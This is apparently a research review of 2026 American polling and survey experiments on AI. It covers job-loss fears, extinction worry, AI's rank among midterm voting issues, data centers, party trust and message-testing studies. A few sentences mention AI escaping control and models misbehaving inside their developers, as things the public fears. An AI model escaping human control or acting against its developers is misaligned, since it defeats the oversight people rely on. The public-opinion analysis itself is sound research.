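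This gap between general and personal worry makes the fear of job losses politically weaker than the 76 percent suggests. People who expect to be laid off have a stronger reason to write to a representative or change their vote than people who expect it to happen to strangers. There is some evidence that seeing AI's effects makes people more willing to support drastic measures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which it described as the two already most exposed to AI.

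### Who gains from AI

Worry about jobs often comes with resentment of the companies that would profit from replacing workers. Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of Democratic strategist David Shor, asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI or give technology companies incentives to innovate and outcompete the rest of the world. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, nearly 60 percent chose helping workers, including half of 2024 Trump voters. Fifty-five percent also agreed that companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, almost twice the share who thought companies should profit as much as the free market allows.

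The wording of the question about workers favored helping them, because the alternative included letting companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". But Blue Rose also tested messages that favored the industry, and more people distrusted them than trusted them. Distrust exceeded trust by 41 points for the claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and by 20 points for the claim that AI's productivity would benefit everyone.

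Some of this hostility has little to do with AI. Sixty-four percent of the same respondents thought things in America were "rigged for the elite", and nearly two-thirds said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. People may be directing an older grievance at AI. If so, their distrust would be easy to arouse, but falling prices could weaken it even if AI became more dangerous.

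Inequality is also one of the few AI dangers on which Travis M. found a political difference. More conservative participants worried slightly less about it. The correlation was −0.22, so politics accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

### Thinking extinction possible, likely or worrying

Surveys on catastrophic AI risk measure at least three things: whether people think a catastrophe is possible, how likely they think it is, and how much they worry about it. A person can think extinction is possible but unlikely and still worry about it a great deal, or expect a catastrophe and feel little about it because it seems distant or beyond anyone's control.

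News reports often confuse seeing a risk with fearing it, though people who see a moderate risk of something, such as a house fire, are seldom terrified of it. In September 2026, three outlets covered what appears to have been a single poll by Politico. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described this belief as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror.

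| What people said about AI | Survey in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | Poll in Anadolu Agency, September | About two-thirds |
| It is likely to cause human extinction | The Argument, May–June | 27% |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% |
| They are concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, March–April | 45% |
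| They are very concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, March–April | 18% |

The gap between two-thirds and 27 percent suggests that many people consider extinction possible but not likely. The two polls were more than three months apart, and the Hugging Face break-in happened between them, so part of the gap could be a change of opinion. Of the 27 percent of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction was likely, nearly all still left AI out of their top two issues.

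In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Their combined share is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure for concern about AI bringing humanity to an end, which is a much more extreme outcome. YouGov also recorded 18 percent as not sure, while about 2 percent gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving those people out raises YouGov's figure to 54 percent and Quinnipiac's to about 74 percent, a gap of 20 points. The difference in wording probably explains much of that gap. Quinnipiac's interviews also took place soon after the leading AI executives had called for a slower pace.

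People's beliefs about such remote events are not very stable. Most of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo in October 2025 thought AI would one day destroy humanity (Android Central, 2025), yet 61 percent of them thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. It is more plausible that many respondents agreed with whichever statement they were shown than that they expected an AI less intelligent than people to destroy humanity. Five months later, YouGov asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and 54 percent said that it was likely or had already happened.

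### Worry about extinction since 2023

In April 2023, within two weeks of the letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the possibility of AI ending the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov has repeated the question since, including that November. The share had fallen to 36 percent by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but it then recovered.

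| | April 2023 | November 2023 | Nov.–Dec. 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |

In the spring of 2026, Americans were no more worried about extinction than they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable. Worry had fallen and then recovered, which looks more like an effect of news coverage, intense in early 2023 and again in 2026, than of progress in AI. The share who were worried may have risen later in 2026, since YouGov found in September that worry had grown among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives.

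Even people who worry about extinction from AI often consider other causes more likely or more worrying. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. The same year, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that Americans thought nuclear war more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes in August 2025, the most common choices were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent).

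People are even less likely to pick AI when they have to think of threats themselves. In one survey, British adults named, without a list, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9 percent mentioned AI, roughly as many as mentioned natural disasters, while 58 percent mentioned climate change and 42 percent nuclear weapons. Nearly half of Americans say they are concerned about extinction from AI when asked, but the idea does not seem to come to mind easily.

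Many people who worry about AI are thinking of what other people might do with it. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans also worried about AI models harming people on their own, according to CBS News, so the 33 percent understates how many take that danger seriously. The two worries can lead to different policies. Stricter checks on customers may keep a powerful model away from terrorists, but they do nothing to stop the model from misbehaving inside the company that built it.

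### Whether worry about jobs can support rules on catastrophic risk

In YouGov's survey, far more people were very concerned about lost jobs than about extinction, but deepfakes, privacy and human oversight all ranked above jobs. The results partly support the columnist Lance Ulanoff, who argued in TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* in September 2026 that talk of extinction had "monopolized public discourse" and that people's real worry was jobs.

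Governments can address many of these worries without making powerful AI any safer, which is a problem for strategists. The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused the widespread problems they feared. A government could pay for either without restricting what AI laboratories train. If it raised the money by taxing AI companies, it would have a reason to want them to grow. Charging data centers more for electricity would protect household bills, and labels would identify fake videos, but neither measure would restrain an AI that escaped control. On this view, Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that any panic would concern "relatively trivial dangers" looks partly right, though unemployment and mass surveillance are not trivial.

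The more hopeful view is that these worries share a cause: distrust of the companies. In a September poll of 1,277 adults, 73 percent said that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Someone who distrusts a company over jobs or deepfakes has little reason to believe its assurances about catastrophe. Bullock and colleagues also found a link between seeing risks in AI and wanting to restrict it, which supports this view.

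The same people often hold both kinds of worry. In the AP-NORC poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, roughly eight in ten adults said protecting workers was highly important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. At least about six in ten must therefore have given both answers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*.

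The hopeful view is stronger for some rules than for others. Slower development would delay job losses as well as any catastrophe, so a worried truck driver and a worried AI researcher could both support it. Independent testing before release could cover scams and harm to children as well as loss of control. The alliance would be weakest if companies offered money to displaced workers in return for avoiding regulation. Blue Rose found that a majority supported helping those workers, but its question did not offer slower development as an alternative, so the result does not show how many people would still want a slowdown after workers received help.

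## How AI ranks among voters' priorities

People who worry about AI also weigh prices, medical bills and wars when they vote. In 2026, only about 1 to 3 percent of Americans named AI or its data centers when pollsters asked for their single top issue. Yet more than half of those who voted in the November midterms called AI data centers a major factor in their decision. Both results can be right, because a voter can consider an issue a major factor without ranking it first.

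Besides open-ended questions and importance ratings, pollsters use lists and forced comparisons. With a list, people can choose only from issues the pollster has selected. In a forced comparison, they see two issues at a time and say which matters more.

### With and without a list

In July 2026, the Pew Research Center used two question formats to ask adults which one issue they would most like to hear the congressional candidates in their district talk about. Half the sample (1,793 people) answered in their own words, and the other half (1,761) chose from five issues or wrote in another. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of answers.

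| Issue | In their own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Government ethics or Trump | 11% | 3% (written in) |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

Two percent of the first group is about 36 people. More than a quarter of that group gave no answer, so technology and AI made up nearly 3 percent of the issues people named. The category is broader than AI, since it could include people who wanted to hear about social media or phones in schools.

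Healthcare's share was almost five times as high when it was listed as an option. Government ethics and Trump were not on the list, so people had to think of them and write them in, and their share fell from 11 to 3 percent. If AI's share had fallen in the same proportion, only about one person in 200 would have written it in. If Pew had listed AI, its share might have risen as healthcare's did, but nobody can tell by how much.

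AI's 2 percent was a small share, but it matched the shares for crime and social issues and exceeded the environment's 1 percent. Although parties have campaigned on these issues for decades, most people who care about crime or the environment would still rather hear about the cost of living.

Wanting to hear about an issue, which is what Pew's question measures, is also slightly different from prioritizing it. Voters may want to hear more about AI than about abortion because they know where the candidates stand on abortion but not on AI. This could make a new issue look more important than it will be when people vote.

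### AI on other pollsters' lists

Many polls of voters' priorities did not list AI as an answer. In February 2026, the polling company Rasmussen Reports asked 1,061 likely midterm voters which issue would matter most to their vote: the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). Voters who cared most about AI had to choose something else, perhaps energy policy if they were worried about data centers, or the economy if they were worried about jobs. AI's absence from the results of such a poll is not evidence that voters ignored it.

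Three percent of voters in an October NBC News poll called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason. A plurality chose the cost of living.

Reason argued that the 3 percent understated the issue. It said voters objected to data centers mainly because they might raise electricity prices, so some anger about them would appear in polls as anger about the cost of living. A post-election survey by Hart Research for Climate Power gives this some support. Battleground voters blamed AI data centers for higher energy prices more than they blamed any other cause, including oil companies and President Trump, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and wants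 new data centers to pay for it, so it had a reason to publicize that finding.

Reason's argument is plausible, but it helps AI strategists less than it might seem to, because lower electricity bills would satisfy these voters without restraining AI. Counting them as AI voters would raise AI's rank by including people who may have no opinion about what the data centers are for.

### Comparing two issues at a time

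AI did better when people compared issues directly. In forced comparisons before the midterms, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion. That result can be consistent with AI's 2 percent share in Pew's open-ended question, as an invented example with 100 voters and three issues shows.

| Voters | Most important | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Prices | AI | Abortion |
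| 10 | Abortion | Prices | AI |

When a pollster asks these voters for their top issue, 90 name prices, 10 name abortion and nobody names AI. When the pollster asks whether AI or abortion matters more, 90 choose AI and 10 choose abortion. An issue that many people consider fairly important does better in a forced comparison than in a top-issue question, which counts only the people who rank it first.

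The comparison is useful because it shows what people think of issues below their first choice, which the other question doesn't measure. But it can mislead anyone trying to predict political pressure. The ten abortion voters in the example might write to their representative and change their vote, as opponents of gun permits did, while the 90 who prefer AI to abortion would still vote based on prices. Blue Rose's ranking is good evidence that AI had become a mainstream concern, but weaker evidence that it had a committed group of voters.

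### Rating each issue separately

AI looks most important when people rate it on its own. In the same July survey, Pew asked how concerned people were about several parts of the economy, and 49 percent were very concerned about the role of AI. More were very concerned about the price of gasoline (56 percent) and electricity (54 percent), and fewer about the difficulty of finding work (44 percent) and the stock market (18 percent).

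Only 2 percent named technology or AI in the open-ended question, so at least 47 percent of adults were very concerned about AI in the economy but would have named another issue or none. Most of them were probably sincere about both. A person can be very concerned about AI and still want candidates to focus on the price of food, which worried a larger majority.

Ratings can also all rise at once, because one issue can gain without another losing. In another Pew survey, 5,103 adults rated national problems in April 2026 (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*). The shares who considered health care costs and the budget deficit very big problems had both grown over the previous year.

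How people feel about the party in power also affects their ratings. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports an October Gallup poll that asked voters how much different issues mattered to their vote. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest, and Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. This may be because people whose party is out of power see more things going wrong and rate nearly everything as more urgent; it is unlikely that Democrats simply have more priorities. A high rating for AI among Democrats in 2026 could therefore partly reflect unhappiness with the government. In Pew's July survey, Democrats were also more concerned than Republicans about most economic issues, but the gap was smaller on AI than on healthcare, housing or food.

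### What congressional staff thought voters wanted

Politicians respond to what they believe voters care about, and much of that belief comes from their staff. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News, a publication that covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which issues would be "MOST important to Americans as they consider who to vote for" that November, and let each person choose three. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6 percent chose AI or data centers, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living and 74 percent for the economy. Staff from the two parties hardly differed, with 7 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans choosing AI.

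The 6 percent is a share of staff members, each of whom gave three answers, so AI received about 2 percent of all answers. That matches its share in Pew's open-ended question a few months later. The comparison is rough because staff were predicting what would affect votes, while Pew asked what people wanted to hear about. But there is no sign here that Congress had badly misjudged how many voters put AI first.

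Staff could be right about the ranking and still underestimate how much voters care about AI. The survey included no questions about how many voters would call AI a major factor or wanted more regulation. Staff who know only that AI ranks near the bottom may conclude that voting against regulation is politically safe, even though roughly two-thirds of Americans thought the government regulated AI too little.

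Some concern about AI may have been counted as concern about energy. Fourteen percent of the staff, including 19 percent of Republican staff, put energy in voters' top three priorities, and some of them may have been thinking of electricity bills near new data centers.

### After the vote: 1 percent and more than half

A week after the 2026 midterms, Brent Buchanan, the chief executive of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that for voters AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". But when Cygnal asked the same voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

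The television networks' exit poll seemed to suggest otherwise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Reason cited an NBC exit poll in which a majority called them a crucial or major factor, and used this as its main evidence that 2026 had been "the data center election".

These are probably two reports of one poll. CBS News said after the 2025 elections that the research firm SSRS had conducted that year's exit poll jointly for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. The 2026 findings also match on building data centers in voters' own communities. CBS reported big majorities against it, and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) put opposition in NBC's poll at about three-quarters. If the networks kept this arrangement in 2026, the second report does not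 independently confirm the first.

The Associated Press was among the partners in 2025, so its 2026 survey may belong to the same project. The 2026 survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The term "exit poll" is slightly dated for this kind of research because many Americans vote early or by mail. SSRS therefore combined interviews at polling places with mailed invitations, phone calls, text messages and online panels. With so many respondents, the wording and format of the question affect the results much more than chance does.

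### How both figures can be true

The invented scores below show how much each of three issues affected the votes of 100 people, on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the issue was a major factor for that voter.

| Voters | Prices | Health care | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 55 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 44 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

If a pollster asks these 100 people what drove their vote and accepts only one answer, the voter in the top row names AI and the other 99 name prices. AI gets 1 percent and ranks near the bottom. If the pollster asks instead whether AI was a major factor, the 55 voters in the middle row also say yes, and AI gets 56 percent, even though everyone answered both questions honestly and no one changed their mind.

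In the second question, prices would get 100 percent and health care 99, so a majority calling AI a major factor does not make it a leading issue. Readers also need to know how many people called other issues major factors. CBS partly answered this by writing that data centers were "not the most crucial issue". The exit poll and Cygnal's findings are consistent on this point.

Voters seem to consider several issues at once. In September 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,000 adults which issues they considered when voting. Its report, *Voter priorities before 2026*, lists issues including inflation (72 percent), healthcare (70 percent), immigration (58 percent), abortion (50 percent), climate and the environment (44 percent) and student loans (24 percent). These shares add up to about 318 percent, so respondents chose at least three issues on average. About 58 percent also said they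 usually considered several issues together. A majority could therefore consider AI data centers when voting while also considering these other issues.

The two polls also covered different subjects. Buchanan spoke of "AI", while the networks reported on "AI data centers". A voter who opposed a nearby data center because of its effect on land, water or electricity could have called data centers a major factor in the exit poll and still passed over "AI" on Cygnal's list. Someone worried about losing a job to software might have chosen "AI" without caring about data centers.

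The exit poll's question was also easier to answer yes to. About three-quarters of voters opposed having a data center nearby, and they could express that opposition again by calling the issue a major factor, without choosing it over any other issue. Some may have sincerely believed it was a major factor even though they had decided how to vote months earlier, since people do not always know whether an issue changed their vote.

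### What a "major factor" says about votes

Neither figure measures how much the issue affects elections. If 560 of 1,000 voters call data centers a major factor, it might be that none of them switched parties over the issue, or that 20 did, which could decide a close race.

CBS found that most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. But most voters who identified as Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Other issues must have mattered more to many of them. Many Democrats who opposed data centers would have voted Democratic whatever the candidates said about data centers.

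Opinions of President Trump are a strong competing explanation for the result. In Pew's July survey, 42 percent of registered voters saw their coming vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22 percent saw it as a vote for him. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 81 percent saw it as a vote against him. A Democrat in this group could sincerely call data centers a major factor in their vote even if they had been certain to vote Democratic since at least the summer.

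AI could have affected more voters than Cygnal's 1 percent, because an issue can decide a person's vote without being that person's first concern. Suppose a voter prefers the Republican by 5 points on immigration, the Democrat by 5 points on health care, and the Democrat by 1 point on data centers. The first two cancel out, so data centers decide the vote even though they matter least to this voter. If Cygnal had asked what drove the decision, the voter would probably have named immigration or health care.

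It is unknown how many voters are so evenly balanced between the parties that AI could decide their vote. They are probably rare, because most Americans have a settled party preference. But campaigns spend most of their money trying to find them, and they need not be among the 1 percent who put AI first. An issue that ranks last in a poll of what drove votes could still help a campaign if it moved a few undecided people and angered nobody else.

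Judging by these surveys, AI was a secondary issue for many voters in 2026 and the main one for very few. Reason's description of a "data center election" goes beyond this evidence, because a majority of voters could call one issue a major factor and say the same of half a dozen others. Even Reason thought it silly to credit the Democrats' large margins to any single issue.

### Whether AI became a higher priority after 2023

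AI very probably ranked higher with voters in 2026 than in 2023, though how much higher is uncertain. Reason argued that nobody would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024, so even 3 percent was a large increase. That is a reasonable guess, since few people outside the industry discussed data centers then, but it is not a poll result. It also doesn't count voters who might have put AI first in 2024 because of concerns about jobs or extinction.

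In June 2018, Pew asked registered voters by telephone which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. The published answers fall into more than 25 categories, many with only 1 percent, and none is for technology or AI. By July 2026, technology and AI had their own category, with 2 percent. Pew had switched from telephone to mainly online interviews, and some answers about technology may have been among the 10 percent it classed as "other" in 2018. Even so, such answers had evidently become common enough to report separately.

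Pollsters' lists of issues also changed. Rasmussen Reports did not include AI in its list in February 2026, nor did Pew in its list of five issues in July. By November, both Cygnal and the networks were asking voters about it. Pollsters have limited space and tend to add an issue when candidates and journalists are discussing it, so their choices are a sign of political and press attention, which may be ahead of voters' attention.

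Concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then stayed level, but AI's priority among voters seems to have risen mainly in 2026. As recently as 2025, Reason called data centers "a practical non-issue". If that timing is right, three years of majority concern did little to make AI a voting issue, and the change came when people could see data centers from the road and connect them with their electricity bills.

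AI might have ranked higher if other problems had been less pressing. Wlezien argued that the problem people name as most important depends partly on how badly other things are going. Between January and July 2026, as US military action against Iran pushed up the price of oil, the share of Americans who were very concerned about gasoline prices rose from 34 to 56 percent. Gasoline prices may have displaced AI in some people's answers, so AI's low share that summer could hide some growth in how much people cared about it.

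A rise that depends on electricity bills may not last. In August 2006, 12 percent of voters in Pew's survey named gas, energy prices or alternative fuels as the issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. In June 2018, only 1 percent did. Americans were still buying fuel, but its price had become less alarming. If new power plants or new rules lowered electricity bills, the share of people who put data centers first could fall in the same way, even as AI continued to advance.

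### Catastrophic risk in the rankings

None of the rankings separates catastrophic AI risk from other concerns about AI. Pew combined AI with technology, Punchbowl News combined it with data centers, and NBC and the exit poll asked about data centers. Cygnal's "AI" category could cover anything from fake videos to human extinction. The rankings can still set a rough upper limit on the share of people who prioritize catastrophic risk. If 2 percent of adults most wanted to hear about technology or AI, probably fewer than 2 percent most wanted to hear about an AI catastrophe.

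The Argument's survey of May and June 2026 comes closest to measuring how many voters prioritize AI because of extinction risk. In it, 27 percent thought extinction likely, but nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. If "nearly all" means at least nine in ten, fewer than 3 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Some of them may have ranked it highly because of their jobs rather than extinction risk. The survey preceded the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' calls for a slower pace, so the share could have been higher by November.

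The AP-NORC question about the importance of keeping AI under human control comes close to isolating concern about loss of control. But respondents rated goals within AI policy, so the result does not show whether they would rate control above lower grocery prices.

The concerns that voters raised with campaign workers and pollsters also had little to do with extinction. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would increase surveillance. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and that they had less and less control over it, but were not angry about one specific thing that AI was doing. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared spending years and taking on debt to learn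 a skill that AI would then make useless.

Mamo's description may partly cover concern about catastrophic risk, because a feeling of lost control is close to what worries many AI researchers. That feeling could lead voters to demand a slowdown in AI, to demand job training, or to vote against whoever is in office. They have not decided which they want, so a politician with a convincing answer could have considerable influence over what their concern achieves.

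### Which party people trusted on AI

Voters who put AI first still had to choose a party, and in the summer of 2026 neither party had a clear lead on the issue. In a report covering 12 policy areas, Daniller and colleagues found that 22 percent of Americans agreed with the Democrats on AI, 23 percent with the Republicans and 51 percent with neither.

| Policy area, July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
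|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Budget deficit | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Healthcare | 42% | 28% | 28% |
| The economy | 37% | 36% | 25% |
| Crime | 29% | 43% | 25% |
| Environment and climate | 44% | 30% | 24% |

On AI, 51 percent of people agreed with neither party, a far higher share than on any other issue. Opinion on the economy was just as evenly divided between the parties, but nearly three-quarters of people agreed with one of them. The 51 percent had either rejected both parties' positions on AI or did not know what they were. The second explanation is likely, because AI was a new issue and neither party had a clear national program for it.

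AP-NORC's September poll found a similarly even division. Without a party that voters trust on AI, the issue's importance to them has less effect on how they vote. Someone whose main issue is crime or healthcare usually knows which party to support, but in July 2026 someone whose main issue was AI had to find out what individual candidates thought, and most voters do not make that effort.

By election day the Democrats may have gained an advantage on data centers. In the Hart Research survey for Climate Power, they led by 21 points on the issue among voters in battleground districts. Climate Power said neither party had led in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. The same voters agreed by 56 to 20 percent that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. That 56 percent is an opinion of a party, which is different from the exit poll's finding that a majority considered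 data centers a factor in their votes.

A 21-point lead is large, and Trump's support for data centers is a plausible reason for it. But the survey covered only battleground districts in an election that the Democrats won easily, and people who have just voted for a party tend to prefer it on most subjects. Climate Power also wanted Democrats to believe the issue had helped them, because the group was urging the new majority in Congress to act on it.

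Even if the lead was real, it was about who should pay for electricity and where companies may build. A voter could trust the Democrats to protect household bills without knowing whether they would require safety tests for powerful AI models.

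## Experiments on what changes opinion about AI

Surveys show that people who distrust AI companies also tend to favor regulation, but not whether the distrust causes the support. Survey experiments can test for causes. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different text or choice, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what each group was shown.

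*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. But these people had chosen to attend, and 93 percent of them agreed at least to some degree before the event, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll. The study also had no random assignment or comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice.

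Most experiments on opinion about AI have measured beliefs about its dangers and support for regulation. Few have measured how much priority people give the issue or whether it changes their votes.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Critics of the open letters said that talk of extinction would distract from harm AI was already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, another read five about present harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style was the same for every group.

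Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which could be chance after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would appear true even if all were false.

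The experiments found no consistent sign that the same headlines made people think AI less capable of causing present harms. The best evidence that warnings about extinction distract from those harms comes from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, readers of these headlines gave ratings 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. There may be a small effect in either direction.

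Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about concern, but the questions they report were about what AI could do, how likely that was and how serious it would be, which is not the same as worry. Participants also rated the importance of other social issues, but the article focuses on the ratings of AI, so it provides little evidence of how much priority people gave AI over those issues.

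Distraction could also happen inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government with 20 AI specialists might assign most of them to catastrophic risk, even if voters remained as worried about bias as before.

### Warnings about lost jobs

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. It recommends talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead, and reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Campaigners helped write the paper, so they know the practical problem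 well but are not neutral about how to solve it.

Telling people that AI will soon take jobs does not necessarily alarm them. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults a forecast that AI could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. Different groups read that this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Support for retraining and for a universal basic income hardly changed.

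The headline overstates the result, because the experiment tested whether forecasts increased worry, not whether people were already worried. The researchers suggest that the distant date seemed more credible. If so, experts who say advanced AI is only two years away may persuade fewer people than they expect. Visible layoffs might still have more effect than a forecast.

In a second experiment, reported in McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), 3,500 Americans read about 1,000 people losing their jobs to automation, to offshoring (moving work abroad) or to a bankruptcy. Automation and offshoring both created more demand for political intervention than bankruptcy did, but only offshoring increased demand for leaders willing to use force or ignore the rules.

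### Why support may not lead to action

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political messages also make people willing to act. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Three groups each read a different statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

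In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how the statements changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
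| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign anything. Voters in a real campaign usually hear both sides. If they respond in the same way, a national debate about AI could increase support for government action while reducing the number of people who will do anything about it.

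The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than this evidence supports. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what campaigners for regulation would say, had the largest effect on support, but it neither increased willingness to sign nor significantly reduced it.

About 43 percent of all participants said they intended to sign the petition, but only around 3 percent did so on the website. The polling company allowed the link to appear only at the end of the survey, which may have lowered the number. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3 percent of the US population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. That projection is very generous, because few people outside a paid survey would be shown a petition just after agreeing to sign it.

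The effects on opinion did not last. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, support for intervention no longer differed according to which statement they had read. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and either could have made people forget a short text. A single reading in October would probably have changed few opinions by January, though campaigns might have a more lasting effect because they repeat their messages.

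The participants also paid far more attention than most voters would. They could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, and about 41 percent made at least one mistake before passing. Someone who sees the same words in an advertisement can ignore them, so the immediate effects in the table are probably larger than those of seeing such a message once in ordinary life.

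### What kind of regulation people prefer

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

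- The aim was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation roughly 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

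The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety when the two aims competed directly. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. For safety proposals to be chosen 56 percent of the time overall, people must have picked them about 61 percent of the time when the other proposal aimed at innovation. That is a clear majority but well below the 80 percent or more who chose safety over speed in some American polls. One possible reason is that the experiment described innovation as a worthwhile aim, while the polls presented it mainly as companies moving fast.

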